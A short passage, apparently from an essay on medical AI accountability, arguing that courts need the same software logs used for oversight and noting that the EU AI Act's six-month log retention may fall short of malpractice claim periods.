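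Courts would need the same records that are used for oversight. To decide whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert, a court would need to know which version of the software was running, what appeared on the screen and how often that alert had been wrong before. The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but patients often have years to bring a malpractice claim. If a hospital deletes its logs after six months, the clinician's signature may be the clearest remaining evidence of who made the decision.
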